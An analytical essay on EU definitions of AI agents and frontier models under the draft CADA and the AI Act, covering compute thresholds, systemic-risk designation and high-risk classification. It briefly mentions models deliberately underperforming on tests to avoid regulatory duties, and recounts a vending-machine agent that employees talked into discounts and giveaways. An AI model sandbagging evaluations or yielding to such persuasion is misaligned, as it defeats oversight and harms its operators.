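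*Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a post on the OECD's AI site, distinguishes "agentic AI" from "AI agents" and reserves the first term for several coordinated agents that divide up tasks and work over long periods with little supervision. CADA uses "AI agent" for both a single agent and a coordinated set, and does not require the set to work over long periods or with little supervision.

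The members of the set do not have to be agents themselves. One system might recognise objects, a second plan movements and a third control a robot arm. Together they perceive and act, although none of them does both. This is sensible, because otherwise a developer could avoid the definition by splitting a product into parts.

The word "coordinated" becomes hard to apply when the parts belong to different companies. Suppose a traveller's assistant requests a seat from an airline's agent, and a bank's agent approves the payment. The three exchange messages and produce one booking, but each acts for a different party and nobody directs all of them. "Coordinated" suggests that someone does the coordinating, but the industry is developing shared protocols so that agents can work together without a common manager. If following the same protocol were enough to count as coordination, the airline's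 agent would form a new "AI agent" with every customer's assistant, and no company would be responsible for the whole.

The rest of the draft does not settle where one agent ends and another begins. Recital 21 calls for "transparency and accountability in multi-agent interactions", which assumes that the agents in a group remain separate. The text makes sense only if a group and its members can all be agents at the same time. This overlap does no harm in a funding programme, but a law that required companies to register each agent would need a way to count them.

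CADA's definition mentions no user or owner, but it could include the relationship between an agent and the person it works for. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted* cites a proposal to measure how far a system has actual authority to represent its user. If a set had to act for the same person or organisation to count as one agent, the travel booking would involve three agents, and a company's team of coding assistants could be one.

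### More precise than "frontier AI"?

The Future of Privacy Forum calls Article 2(5) the more precise of the two definitions. This is clearly right in one respect, because an assessor can apply Article 2(5) by examining the product alone, without choosing a benchmark, a margin or a date.

The definition works less well for borderline products, each of which can fall inside or outside it depending on how one reads a few ordinary words.

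| Product | In, if | Out, if |
|---|---|---|
| Learning thermostat | Tools are optional | It must choose between software tools, or its learning is only basic statistics |
| Robot vacuum cleaner that recognises objects | Tools are optional, or its brush is one | It must choose between software tools |
| Chatbot that sometimes searches the web | A search query or a displayed answer is an action | It must change something outside the conversation |
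| Fixed workflow with one model step | Sorting different inputs counts as adapting, and tools are optional | It must choose its tools or change its plan |
| Agents of different firms, taken as one agent | A shared protocol is coordination | One party must direct the set |

Article 2(5) is thus more precise about what kind of thing an agent is than about how much of each quality it needs. A dispute about "as needed" could concern any company that has put a language model into its office software, whereas a dispute about "approach" in the definition of frontier AI concerns the relatively few general models near the top of the rankings.

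### What depends on the term

For now, these doubts have few legal consequences. The sixth operational objective of the Leadership Initiatives, in Article 3 of the European Commission's draft, is to support advanced platforms for deploying AI agents on a large scale. Under Article 4(6), the initiatives are to pursue this objective by supporting secure platforms for developing, deploying and orchestrating "advanced AI agents", and by helping to develop methods for testing such agents throughout their lifecycle. Orchestration means assigning work to several agents, passing results between them and controlling what each may do.

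The support therefore goes to platforms and test methods, so an ordinary product gains nothing by qualifying as an agent. Article 4(6) also adds the word "advanced", which the draft does not define. An official could cite it to reject a platform for thermostats even if the thermostats met every condition in Article 2(5).

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) include a programme on AI agents as their seventh grand challenge. It would fund a European orchestration framework, including open cloud platforms for managing large numbers of agents and research on groups of agents that outperform single systems. The suggested uses are healthcare, cybersecurity and basic science.

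Agent projects would have a weaker claim to computing time than frontier AI projects because Article 9 does not mention agents, even among the kinds of AI for which it requires only an effort to provide that time. A consortium that wanted to train a model for agents would do better to apply under the third grand challenge, on frontier AI, whose aims include "agentic capabilities".

CADA's strictest rules, those on cloud services for public bodies, do not depend on the term either. Under recital 10, on-demand access to a remotely hosted AI system is a cloud computing service, whether or not the system is an agent. The service includes only the delivery, not the system or its model. A ministry that rented an agent online could therefore demand safeguards for where its data goes, but the cloud criteria would not cover whether the agent behaves reliably.

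Recital 21 says the testing work should "minimise unintended autonomous behaviour". A narrower definition of "AI agent" would help with this even without any duties on companies. Article 2(5) covers both coding assistants and robot vacuum cleaners, but checking whether a coding assistant deletes files without being asked takes different methods from checking whether a vacuum cleaner falls down the stairs. The Commission would have to specify in its calls for projects which agents it wants researchers to test.

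## The EU AI Act's test for the most capable models

The AI Act's safety duties for the strongest models apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A general-purpose AI model belongs to this class if its capabilities match those of the best models or if the Commission designates it. Only models can belong to the class, so a chatbot built on such a model is outside it, but the duties attached to the model still apply when its developer builds it into a product.

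### A model that can do many things

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different systems. The definition applies whether the developer sells the model or gives it away, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

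The article does not specify how many tasks a model must perform or how well. The European Commission decided that a list of tasks was not feasible and looked for a criterion that small companies could check easily. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025), a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, including speech and computer code, or turn text into images or video. The Commission singled out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

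These two conditions are only an indication, and the definition prevails where they conflict with it. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech produces text and is well over the compute threshold, but it is not general-purpose because it does only one task. A smaller model that can do many different tasks is general-purpose despite its low training compute.

The figure of 10^23 is based on recital 98, which suggests that models should count as general if they have at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training) and were trained on a large amount of data. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models of roughly that size and found values between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23. The compute figure matches the parameter count only loosely. One model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below 10^23, while another with only 600 million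 is above it because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much data. The first model would count as general under the recital, but the guidelines' figure indicates that it should not.

The Commission's consultation draft proposed 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison, *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after removing several academic and non-profit research models from its examples because it judged that they did not represent the models the Act should cover.

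### Capabilities on the level of the best

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced general-purpose models. The guidelines confirm that this threshold changes as more advanced models appear.

The Act refers to the "most advanced" models in the plural but does not specify how many it means. If the phrase covers only the joint leaders, the second-best model may fail the test because it does not match the best. If it covers a leading group, a model qualifies by matching the group's weakest member. The European Commission asks whether a model is "amongst" the most advanced, which suggests a group, but it has not said how large the group is. The word "recorded" limits the comparison to capabilities that someone has measured.

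Systemic risk, under Article 3(65), is a risk specific to these high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the model. Read literally, the word "specific" excludes harms that a less capable model could cause just as well, such as a flood of junk e-mail, if an older model writes it as convincingly as the newest one.

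### Three routes into the class

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to the class if technical tools and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

A model far below that figure could in principle enter the class on its test results alone, but this route is not yet in use because the Commission still has to specify the tools and benchmarks in delegated acts. Until it does, its guidelines require a provider to notify it only when a model crosses the compute threshold or when the provider heavily modifies a model already in the class. The Commission also says in its answers to frequent questions that it does not expect providers of models below 10^25 FLOP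 to notify it or follow the safety rules unless it has designated the model. Developers therefore currently apply a compute test, although the definition is about capability. Neither the guidelines nor the answers are binding, so a court could still hold that a small model with leading capabilities was in the class all along.

Designation is the route for models that the compute figure misses. Annex XIII, a copy of which is in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, lists what the Commission must take into account:

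- the number of parameters
- the size or quality of the training data
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost and duration
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on benchmarks, along with its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered businesses use the model
- the number of registered end users.

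The annex does not weight these criteria, and a model need not meet all of them. A model of modest ability could qualify through its impact if thousands of European companies depend on it.

The Commission can start the procedure itself or act on an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when the Commission published *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) on 31 July.

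### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition or of learning that the model will meet it. Providers usually know this in advance, because training a large model requires reserving computing capacity well ahead of time. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate the total compute before the main training run begins. A company that plans in March to use 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP on a run starting in June would have to notify in March. If the estimate is below the threshold, the company must keep monitoring its compute while it develops the model.

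A provider can contest the classification when it notifies the European Commission. It can argue that the presumption is wrong because its model is not among the most advanced, and support this with test results or forecasts. Alternatively, it can accept that the model is highly capable but argue that specific characteristics rule out systemic risk. The Commission places the burden of proof on the provider and considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. It does not accept safety measures as a reason for exclusion. A filter that blocks questions about weapons may reduce a risk, but in the Commission's view the underlying model still presents it.

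The duties apply during the dispute. If the provider wins, they end on the day the Commission informs it of the decision, and the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

Article 52 is less clear about models that fall behind later. Providers of designated models may ask for a reassessment six months after designation if they have new reasons. The article has no matching procedure for models classified through the compute presumption. A model that was among the best in 2024 but is mediocre by the end of 2026 no longer fits the wording of Article 3(64), but its training compute still exceeds the presumption's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

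Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The Commission's announcement of 31 July 2026 mentions neither such a list nor any designated model. In its work with developers, the Commission has so far relied on notifications and what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Most of the relevant providers have signed its voluntary code of practice, which sets out ways to comply.

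### What the provider has to do

Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* page reproduces the duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. Their providers must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
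- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and its hardware against attackers.

A developer that releases its model under an open-source licence and makes the parameters public is exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order a provider to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk systems but left the wording of Articles 51 and 52 unchanged.

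### From "foundation model" to "systemic risk"

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI by its use and had no rules for models as such. In December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council agreed on a version with provisions for "general purpose AI systems". Parliament went further in June 2023 by setting rules for "foundation models", a term that researchers at Stanford University had introduced two years earlier. It defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Providers of all such models would have had the same basic duties, however capable the model.

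That autumn Spain, which was chairing the Council, proposed heavier duties for "very capable" foundation models. In November France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models. They wanted the law to regulate applications and leave the models to codes of conduct. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies that hoped to compete with the American developers. The Commission then proposed a compromise that replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and kept a stricter tier for the most capable models. Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023.

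The change of term also changed the test. Parliament's definition referred to how a developer had trained the model and what it had designed the model for. The final text instead defines the model by what it can do, and gives training on a large amount of data only as an example, introduced by "including where". A developer therefore cannot avoid the definition by saying it intended the model for a narrower purpose.

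The two tiers settled the political dispute because the heavier duties would apply to very few companies. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission wrote that "a handful of companies" were developing models with systemic risk, and that the set of such models would change with the state of the art.

### How to count the operations

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to compute a prediction and about four more to adjust the parameters. The guidelines therefore offer a simple approximation for many large language models:

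training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The table applies it to four invented models.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Probably not general-purpose |
| 2 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^23 | Probably general-purpose, if it generates language |
| 200 billion | 8 trillion | 9.6 × 10^24 | General-purpose, but no presumption of high-impact capabilities |
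| 200 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | The presumption applies |

The last two models differ only in that one was trained on a quarter more text. Users might hardly notice the difference, but only one of the developers has to notify the Commission.

The boundary is also less exact than it looks, because the European Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. If the developer of the third model reports 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure may be anywhere from 6.7 × 10^24 to 1.25 × 10^25, and the upper part of that range is above the threshold.

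The formula works only for models that use all their parameters for every token, and many recent models use only a small part at a time. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the 37 billion in the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold. Using all 671 billion would give a figure 18 times as high, which is above the threshold.

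Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed they achieve. At the speed and utilisation that the guidelines assume for one common Nvidia chip, 10,000 such chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in just over 23 days.

Developers count different operations toward each threshold. For the 10^23 threshold, they count only those that directly update the model's parameters, while for 10^25 they count nearly all operations that improved the model's capabilities.

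| Activity | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Main training run and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private training data with another model, including data the developer discards | Yes |
| Earlier training of weights (a model's learned parameters) that the developer reuses or merges | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a parent model whose outputs the new model learns from | No |
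| Training a separate model that scores answers | No |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | No |

In May 2026, the only version on the Commission's page for the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) was still the one from July 2025.

### When another company modifies the model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further on their own data. The Act does not specify when this makes them providers of a new model. The guidelines suggest that it does if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, because a change that large should alter the model significantly.

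For the model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 4 × 10^24 FLOP. By the same formula, a company would have to train the model on more than 3.3 trillion further tokens to exceed it. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the limit. A company that exceeded it would become the provider of a model with systemic risk and have to notify the Commission. If the modified model is not classed as having systemic risk, the new provider's documentation duties cover only the modification.

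If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. For one of the biggest models, trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a company that knows the figure can use up to 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP to modify it before becoming a provider, about 50 times as much as a company that can't estimate it.

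The rule leaves a gap for models just below the threshold. Suppose a second company adds 10^24 FLOP to the model trained with 9.6 × 10^24. The total is 1.06 × 10^25, so the presumption should apply. But the second company added far less than a third of the original compute, so it is not a provider under the guidelines, and the first company did not carry out the modification. It is therefore unclear whether either company has to notify the Commission. The Commission could close the gap case by case, since the one-third figure is only an indication.

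### What training compute fails to measure

The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. One reason is that developers keep finding ways to train models more efficiently. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace has continued, a result that took 10^25 FLOP in August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force, took about 1.25 × 10^24 two years later. For example, the developer of DeepSeek-V3 reported results comparable to those of leading closed models, with training compute at roughly a third of the EU's threshold.

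Distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on the outputs of a larger one, widens the gap between compute and capability. For example, a developer might use a parent model with a trillion parameters and 10^26 FLOP of training to generate a trillion tokens of private training data, which takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on this data and 10 trillion other tokens takes another 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total is about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, because the parent's own training does not count. If the developer made the generated data public, the total would fall by half. The guidelines do count the parent's training if the student starts from the parent's weights, so the total depends on how the developer transfers the ability.

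Reinforcement learning could take a model over the threshold months after its developer had correctly estimated that the main training run fell below it, and possibly after release. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks and the developer's software rewards the attempts that succeed. It used to take a small share of training compute, but in July 2025 the American company xAI announced that it had trained Grok 4 this way on the scale of its main training run. The guidelines cover most of this compute because it updates the model's parameters, and their rule on private generated data also fits the attempts. Our invented model with 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP could produce and learn from only 250 billion tokens of its own attempts before it crossed the threshold.

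Thresholds for training compute do not count the compute a model uses while it answers. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a reasoning test run by the ARC Prize Foundation. With the same training compute but 172 times as much compute per task, it scored 87.5%.

These criticisms mostly concern strong models that the threshold misses, but it also covers models that are no longer strong. The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. A hundred models can't all match the most advanced ones in any ordinary sense, so the presumption already covers more than the definition behind it. The difference will grow unless the Commission raises the threshold or accepts many rebuttals.

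### The case for keeping a number

The main advantage of compute is that a developer knows it before the model exists, so a regulator can use it to start discussing risks during development. Test results come only after training, when the developer has already spent the money and may be about to release the model.

Compute is also harder to dispute than capability, because training leaves records of which chips were used and for how long. A developer can argue over which benchmarks matter, and it could deliberately make a model perform badly on a test if a high score would bring new duties. The 30% margin leaves some room for dispute near the threshold, but it hardly matters for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

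Defenders of the compute threshold can add that the Act doesn't rely on it alone. The Commission can designate a distilled model with dangerous abilities even if it falls below the threshold, and the provider of a large model with weak abilities can rebut the presumption that it poses systemic risk. Rebuttal is easier to use because the provider starts it and supplies the evidence. Before it can designate a model, the Commission has to find out about it, and nobody was obliged to report it. Public benchmarks make that fairly easy for a famous model such as DeepSeek-V3, but it is much harder for one that a company sells to a few customers.

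The Commission must also adjust the threshold by delegated act when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". Recital 111, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, calls the figure "initial" and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change it. The threshold was still 10^25 in the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026.

Whether the figure should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If it is meant to supervise every model above a certain level of danger, it should fall, because better algorithms let developers reach that level with less compute. A figure meant to single out the most advanced models of the day should instead rise with the size of the largest training runs. A single number cannot serve both purposes for long, because they require it to move in opposite directions. Article 3(64) supports the second purpose, though many people who worry about dangerous capabilities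 favor the first.

A capability test could eventually replace the compute threshold. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) coordinated experts who wrote six reports on how to classify models, including one on compute thresholds. Another, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes combining a diverse set of existing benchmarks. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so principal components analysis, a statistical method, can reduce many scores to one or a few that capture most of the differences between models. The Commission could then classify models by these combined scores. This would be much closer to the wording of Article 3(64), though someone would still have to choose the benchmarks and set the cutoff for the leading group. Compute works well as a first filter, but the argument for it is weakest when it is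 also the only test that developers have to apply to themselves, as it is now.

### "Match or exceed" beside "approach"

The verb "approach" makes CADA's test for frontier AI looser than the AI Act's test for high-impact capabilities, since a model can approach the state of the art without reaching it. On the Artificial Analysis scores from November 2026, a model with 44 points might approach one with 65, depending on the margin allowed, but clearly does not match it.

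The compute presumption can reverse this order, so the stricter verb does not always produce the smaller class. If the developer of the 44-point model had trained it with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the model would be in the AI Act's class until the Commission accepted a rebuttal, but it might still be too far behind to count as frontier AI. A distilled model with 60 points and 4 × 10^24 FLOP would very probably be frontier AI under CADA, but its developer would have no safety duties under Article 55 unless the Commission designated the model.

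Under the AI Act, a developer above the compute threshold must prove that its model is not among the most advanced, whereas an applicant under CADA would have to persuade the Commission that its project focuses on frontier AI. In the same year, a European company could apply for computing time by arguing that its model approaches the state of the art, and contest its classification under the AI Act by arguing that the model does not match it. The two claims are consistent, and the Commission would judge both.

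## The EU AI Act's choice not to define AI agents

Unlike CADA, the AI Act does not define AI agents. It applies to them through terms that lawmakers wrote for AI in general. On the AI Act Service Desk, a help site for companies that have to comply, the European Commission says that agents are not a separate category, but that the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are "sufficient to cover" them.

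In the rest of the page, the Commission is more cautious, saying that an agent will "typically" contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, because it usually has some form of interface. The Commission finds it hard to be more exact while "agent" has no legal definition and people use the term for different things. It calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and has invited bids for work on evaluating their safety and security.

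Few products are exceptions of the kind that "typically" allows. An agent without a general-purpose model, such as one trained only to trade electricity, is still an AI system. So is an agent that runs unattended on a server, because recital 97 mentions a user interface only as an example of what turns a model into a system. The clearest exception is the software that runs an agent's loop, when it is published without a model. This software performs no inference, so it is probably not an AI system until someone connects a model to it.

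### The rules that apply to agents

The Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025. For agents, the Commission stresses the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. It expects developers to build in safeguards where such practices are reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

According to *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026), who breaks the law depends on the ban. The paper argues that a provider can violate the ban on manipulation merely because its agent can manipulate people, even if nobody intended that. This reading goes further than the Commission's wording and would put almost any persuasive chatbot at risk of violating the ban. For other bans, such as the one on inferring workers' emotions, the provider is responsible only if it designed the system for that purpose, while a deployer is responsible whenever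 it uses the system that way. The ban on live facial recognition by police in public places covers only use, so only the deployer can break it.

Transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, and the Commission published guidelines on them two weeks earlier (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia*). A provider must ensure that people who interact directly with an AI system know that it is one, unless this is obvious. Hacker and Holweg read "directly" narrowly. If an agent fails to book a table online and e-mails the restaurant instead, they think it need not disclose that it is an AI, because the staff only receive its output. This distinction is harder to draw once the restaurant replies and the agent writes back.

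Providers must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. For certain systems on the market before August, this duty began on 2 December 2026. A separate rule covers text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Under this rule, a company that lets an agent compile a news digest and send it to clients with no human editor must label the digest as AI-generated.

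The Act's heaviest duties on AI systems apply only to high-risk ones. This year's amendments delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

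The developer of the underlying model also has duties, and the model's autonomy and tools can count towards designation under Annex XIII. But the tools often come from the company that builds the agent, so the same model can look harmless in one product and worrying in another. Designation would still place the safety duties on the model's developer, not on a separate company that added the tools. The developer has to consider how others might use the model in agents.

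### From booking flights to screening applicants

Suppose a software company sells an office assistant, a language model connected to a browser, an email account and a calendar. An employer uses it to book business trips. A month later, the personnel department uses the same software, unchanged, to read 400 applications for an accounting job, score each one and propose ten people for interview.

| | Booking travel | Screening applicants |
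|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | Apply | Apply |
| Transparency | Applies if the assistant chats with a person, such as a hotel clerk | Applies if it chats with applicants |
| High-risk class | No | Yes, under point 4(a) of Annex III |
| Extra duties on the provider | None | Risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and a conformity assessment |
| Duties on the model's developer | Unchanged | Unchanged |
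| Data protection law | Applies to travellers' data | Applies, including the limits on fully automated decisions |

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as stated in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how to apply this test. Annex III covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement, but only the specific uses listed under each area count.

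Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider exempt an AI system used in personnel work from the high-risk category if the system does only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks and does not profile people. The European Commission would allow the exemption for software that converts application files to another format or sorts degrees into standard categories. The exemption no longer applies once the software scores people's suitability. A program that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of required skills can also be exempt, but a program that determines which skills the job needs cannot.

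Under the draft guidelines, a provider also cannot escape the high-risk rules "simply by adding" a requirement for human involvement. If the assistant ranks applicants and a recruiter may override the ranking, the system is still high-risk because the ranking shapes the decision. Human oversight is itself a requirement for high-risk systems.

### Who becomes responsible for the new use

Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose becomes its provider. If the software company in the example had clearly excluded recruitment, the employer would have taken on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment, for a product it did not build, perhaps without realising it.

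The result would be different if the company had advertised an assistant "for all your office work". Under the European Commission's draft, a system presented as broadly applicable counts as intended for high-risk uses too, unless the provider consistently limits or excludes them. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the assistant sorting applications. The software company would then be the provider of a high-risk system from the day it started selling.

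Hacker and Holweg had argued the opposite a month before the draft came out, saying that a general purpose alone cannot make a system high-risk because the provider must have intended it for a listed use. They point out that Article 25 expressly covers general-purpose systems that become high-risk when someone repurposes them, which would be redundant if all such systems were high-risk from the start.

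That argument defeats an automatic rule, but the draft's rule is not quite automatic. A provider that excludes recruitment throughout its materials stays outside the high-risk class, and Article 25 still applies to a customer who ignores the exclusion. But the draft does reverse the default by treating a provider's silence as an intention to cover every use, which is hard to reconcile with a definition based on what the provider specified. This matters a lot for agents, because providers often market them mainly on the range of tasks they can do.

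### Several agents with one purpose

A developer could try to avoid the high-risk classification by dividing recruitment work among several agents. One might extract qualifications from applications, another compare them with the job description, a third collect the results and a fourth send invitations. The first and fourth agents look like clerical software when considered separately.

The European Commission's draft treats several AI systems as a single system if they form part of a larger one and their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. An exemption for one part does not exempt the whole configuration if the whole influences the decision. The draft expressly applies this principle to "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions", if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

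Separable parts can still be exempt. A calendar agent that only finds free meeting rooms would probably qualify, even if the personnel department uses it every day, because it neither structures the assessment of applicants nor supplies information for it. An agent that decides which qualifications to pass on for comparison would not be exempt.

The rule works best when one company has assembled the parts. If an employer connects a scoring agent from one firm to a search agent from another, the draft's paragraph on linked systems makes the combination high-risk but does not specify who its provider is. The employer is the most likely provider, because it chose the combined purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, which could clarify who counts as the provider.

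The guidelines on high-risk systems are not final. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for them (Secure Privacy, *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*), but the Commission published even the draft more than three months late. The consultation ran until 23 July (European Commission, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*), and there was no sign of an adopted version by early December. Even the final text will not be binding, so a court could reject the rules on linked agents and on broadly advertised products.

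### The case for having no definition

*AI Agents Under EU Law*, led by Luca Nannini, calls the absence of a definition "a deliberate design choice". The Act regulates AI systems by what they do rather than how they are built, so lawmakers do not have to revise it for each new design. The paper matches agents to each part of the Act's definition of an AI system. "Varying levels of autonomy" covers both an agent that asks for approval before every step and one that never asks, and the reference to influencing physical or virtual environments covers tool use.

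The Act's neutral wording was deliberate, but lawmakers may have given agents less thought than that word suggests. They settled the Act's main terms in 2023, before companies used agents widely. The Parliament and the Council still left out the term "AI agent" when they amended the Act in 2026, with agents already on the market.

The travel and recruitment example supports the paper's argument, because a definition of agents would have treated both uses alike, although only the recruitment use can keep someone from getting a job. *AI Agents Under EU Law* names three things that determine an agent's duties: the field in which it operates, the actions it takes outside its own software, and the people whose rights those actions affect. The law firm Steptoe likewise ties an agent's duties more to its use and context than to its architecture.

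Because the wording is neutral, a provider also gains nothing under the AI Act by arguing that its product is merely a workflow or an assistant rather than an agent, as long as it is an AI system. If a new use proves dangerous, the Commission can add it to Annex III by delegated act, subject to conditions in the Act, without first deciding whether the products involved are agents.

### Is an action an output?

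The most direct challenge to the Commission's position came from Parliament. The news service MLex reported in *How will AI agents be regulated under AI Act* that a lawmaker had asked how the Act would regulate agents and whether a dedicated strategy was planned. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, shared "preliminary observations" in late 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of Parliament, then asked for clarification, warning that the Act's definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions.

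Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The list does not include actions, so one could argue that an agent that deletes a file or pays an invoice has done something other than generate an output.

Hacker and Holweg have a good answer. The words "such as" introduce examples, so the list is open, and an agent's actions depend on text or numbers that its model has already produced. When a coding assistant deletes a file, the model first outputs a request, which ordinary software then carries out. An output only has to be able to influence an environment, and a deletion request clearly can.

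Hacker and Holweg find a harder problem at the boundary between model and system. The Act does not define "AI model" or specify how to treat additions to a model that fall short of a finished product. One example is a component that looks up documents before the model answers. They treat it as part of the system because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. If it counted as part of the model, a company that connected a model to its own files might become the provider of a general-purpose model. The same reasoning would make an agent's tools and loop part of the system, but this is an interpretation, which a definition could have settled.

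Virkkunen returned to the subject in April 2026, saying that the Act covers agents mainly through their elements of general-purpose AI systems, along with the transparency rules for generative AI, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*. The Act defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes. But as Hacker and Holweg observe, this label adds hardly any duties. The extra rules apply either to the model or to a high-risk purpose. Under Virkkunen's reading, most agents therefore fall within a defined legal category, but their builders learn little from it about what they must do.

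### Objections to the duties

Other critics accept that agents are AI systems but doubt that the rules suit them. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) begins with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The agent found suppliers and adjusted its stock, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who persuaded it to. An improved version at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

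These losses came from weeks of small decisions, not from any single output. The Act requires accuracy and robustness only of high-risk systems, and running a vending machine is not a high-risk use. Adding a definition of "AI agent" would change nothing here unless lawmakers also attached duties to it.

The same article objects that the Act is built around artefacts, meaning separate models and systems that an assessor can examine before they go on sale. This approach assumes that a product has clear boundaries, its risks stay fairly stable and each company has a distinct role. An agent, however, can encounter new websites, tools and other agents every day. *AI Agents Under EU Law* supports neutral wording but concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that its provider cannot trace.

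This objection concerns both the Act's duties and its definition of "AI system". A new term for agents would only add another artefact to the list. Gardhouse and colleagues instead want closer monitoring after release, so that authorities can intervene while an agent is operating.

They also describe a problem of "many hands". Suppose the recruitment assistant rejects everyone who has taken parental leave. The cause could be the model, the software company's instructions, a plug-in that misreads dates, or the employer's settings. The Act requires the model's developer to give companies that build on the model enough information to meet their own duties, but each company may still see only its own part. Supervision is similarly split between the Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, and national authorities, which oversee most systems. These are faults in how the Act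 distributes duties and powers, and they would remain even if everyone agreed on what an agent is.

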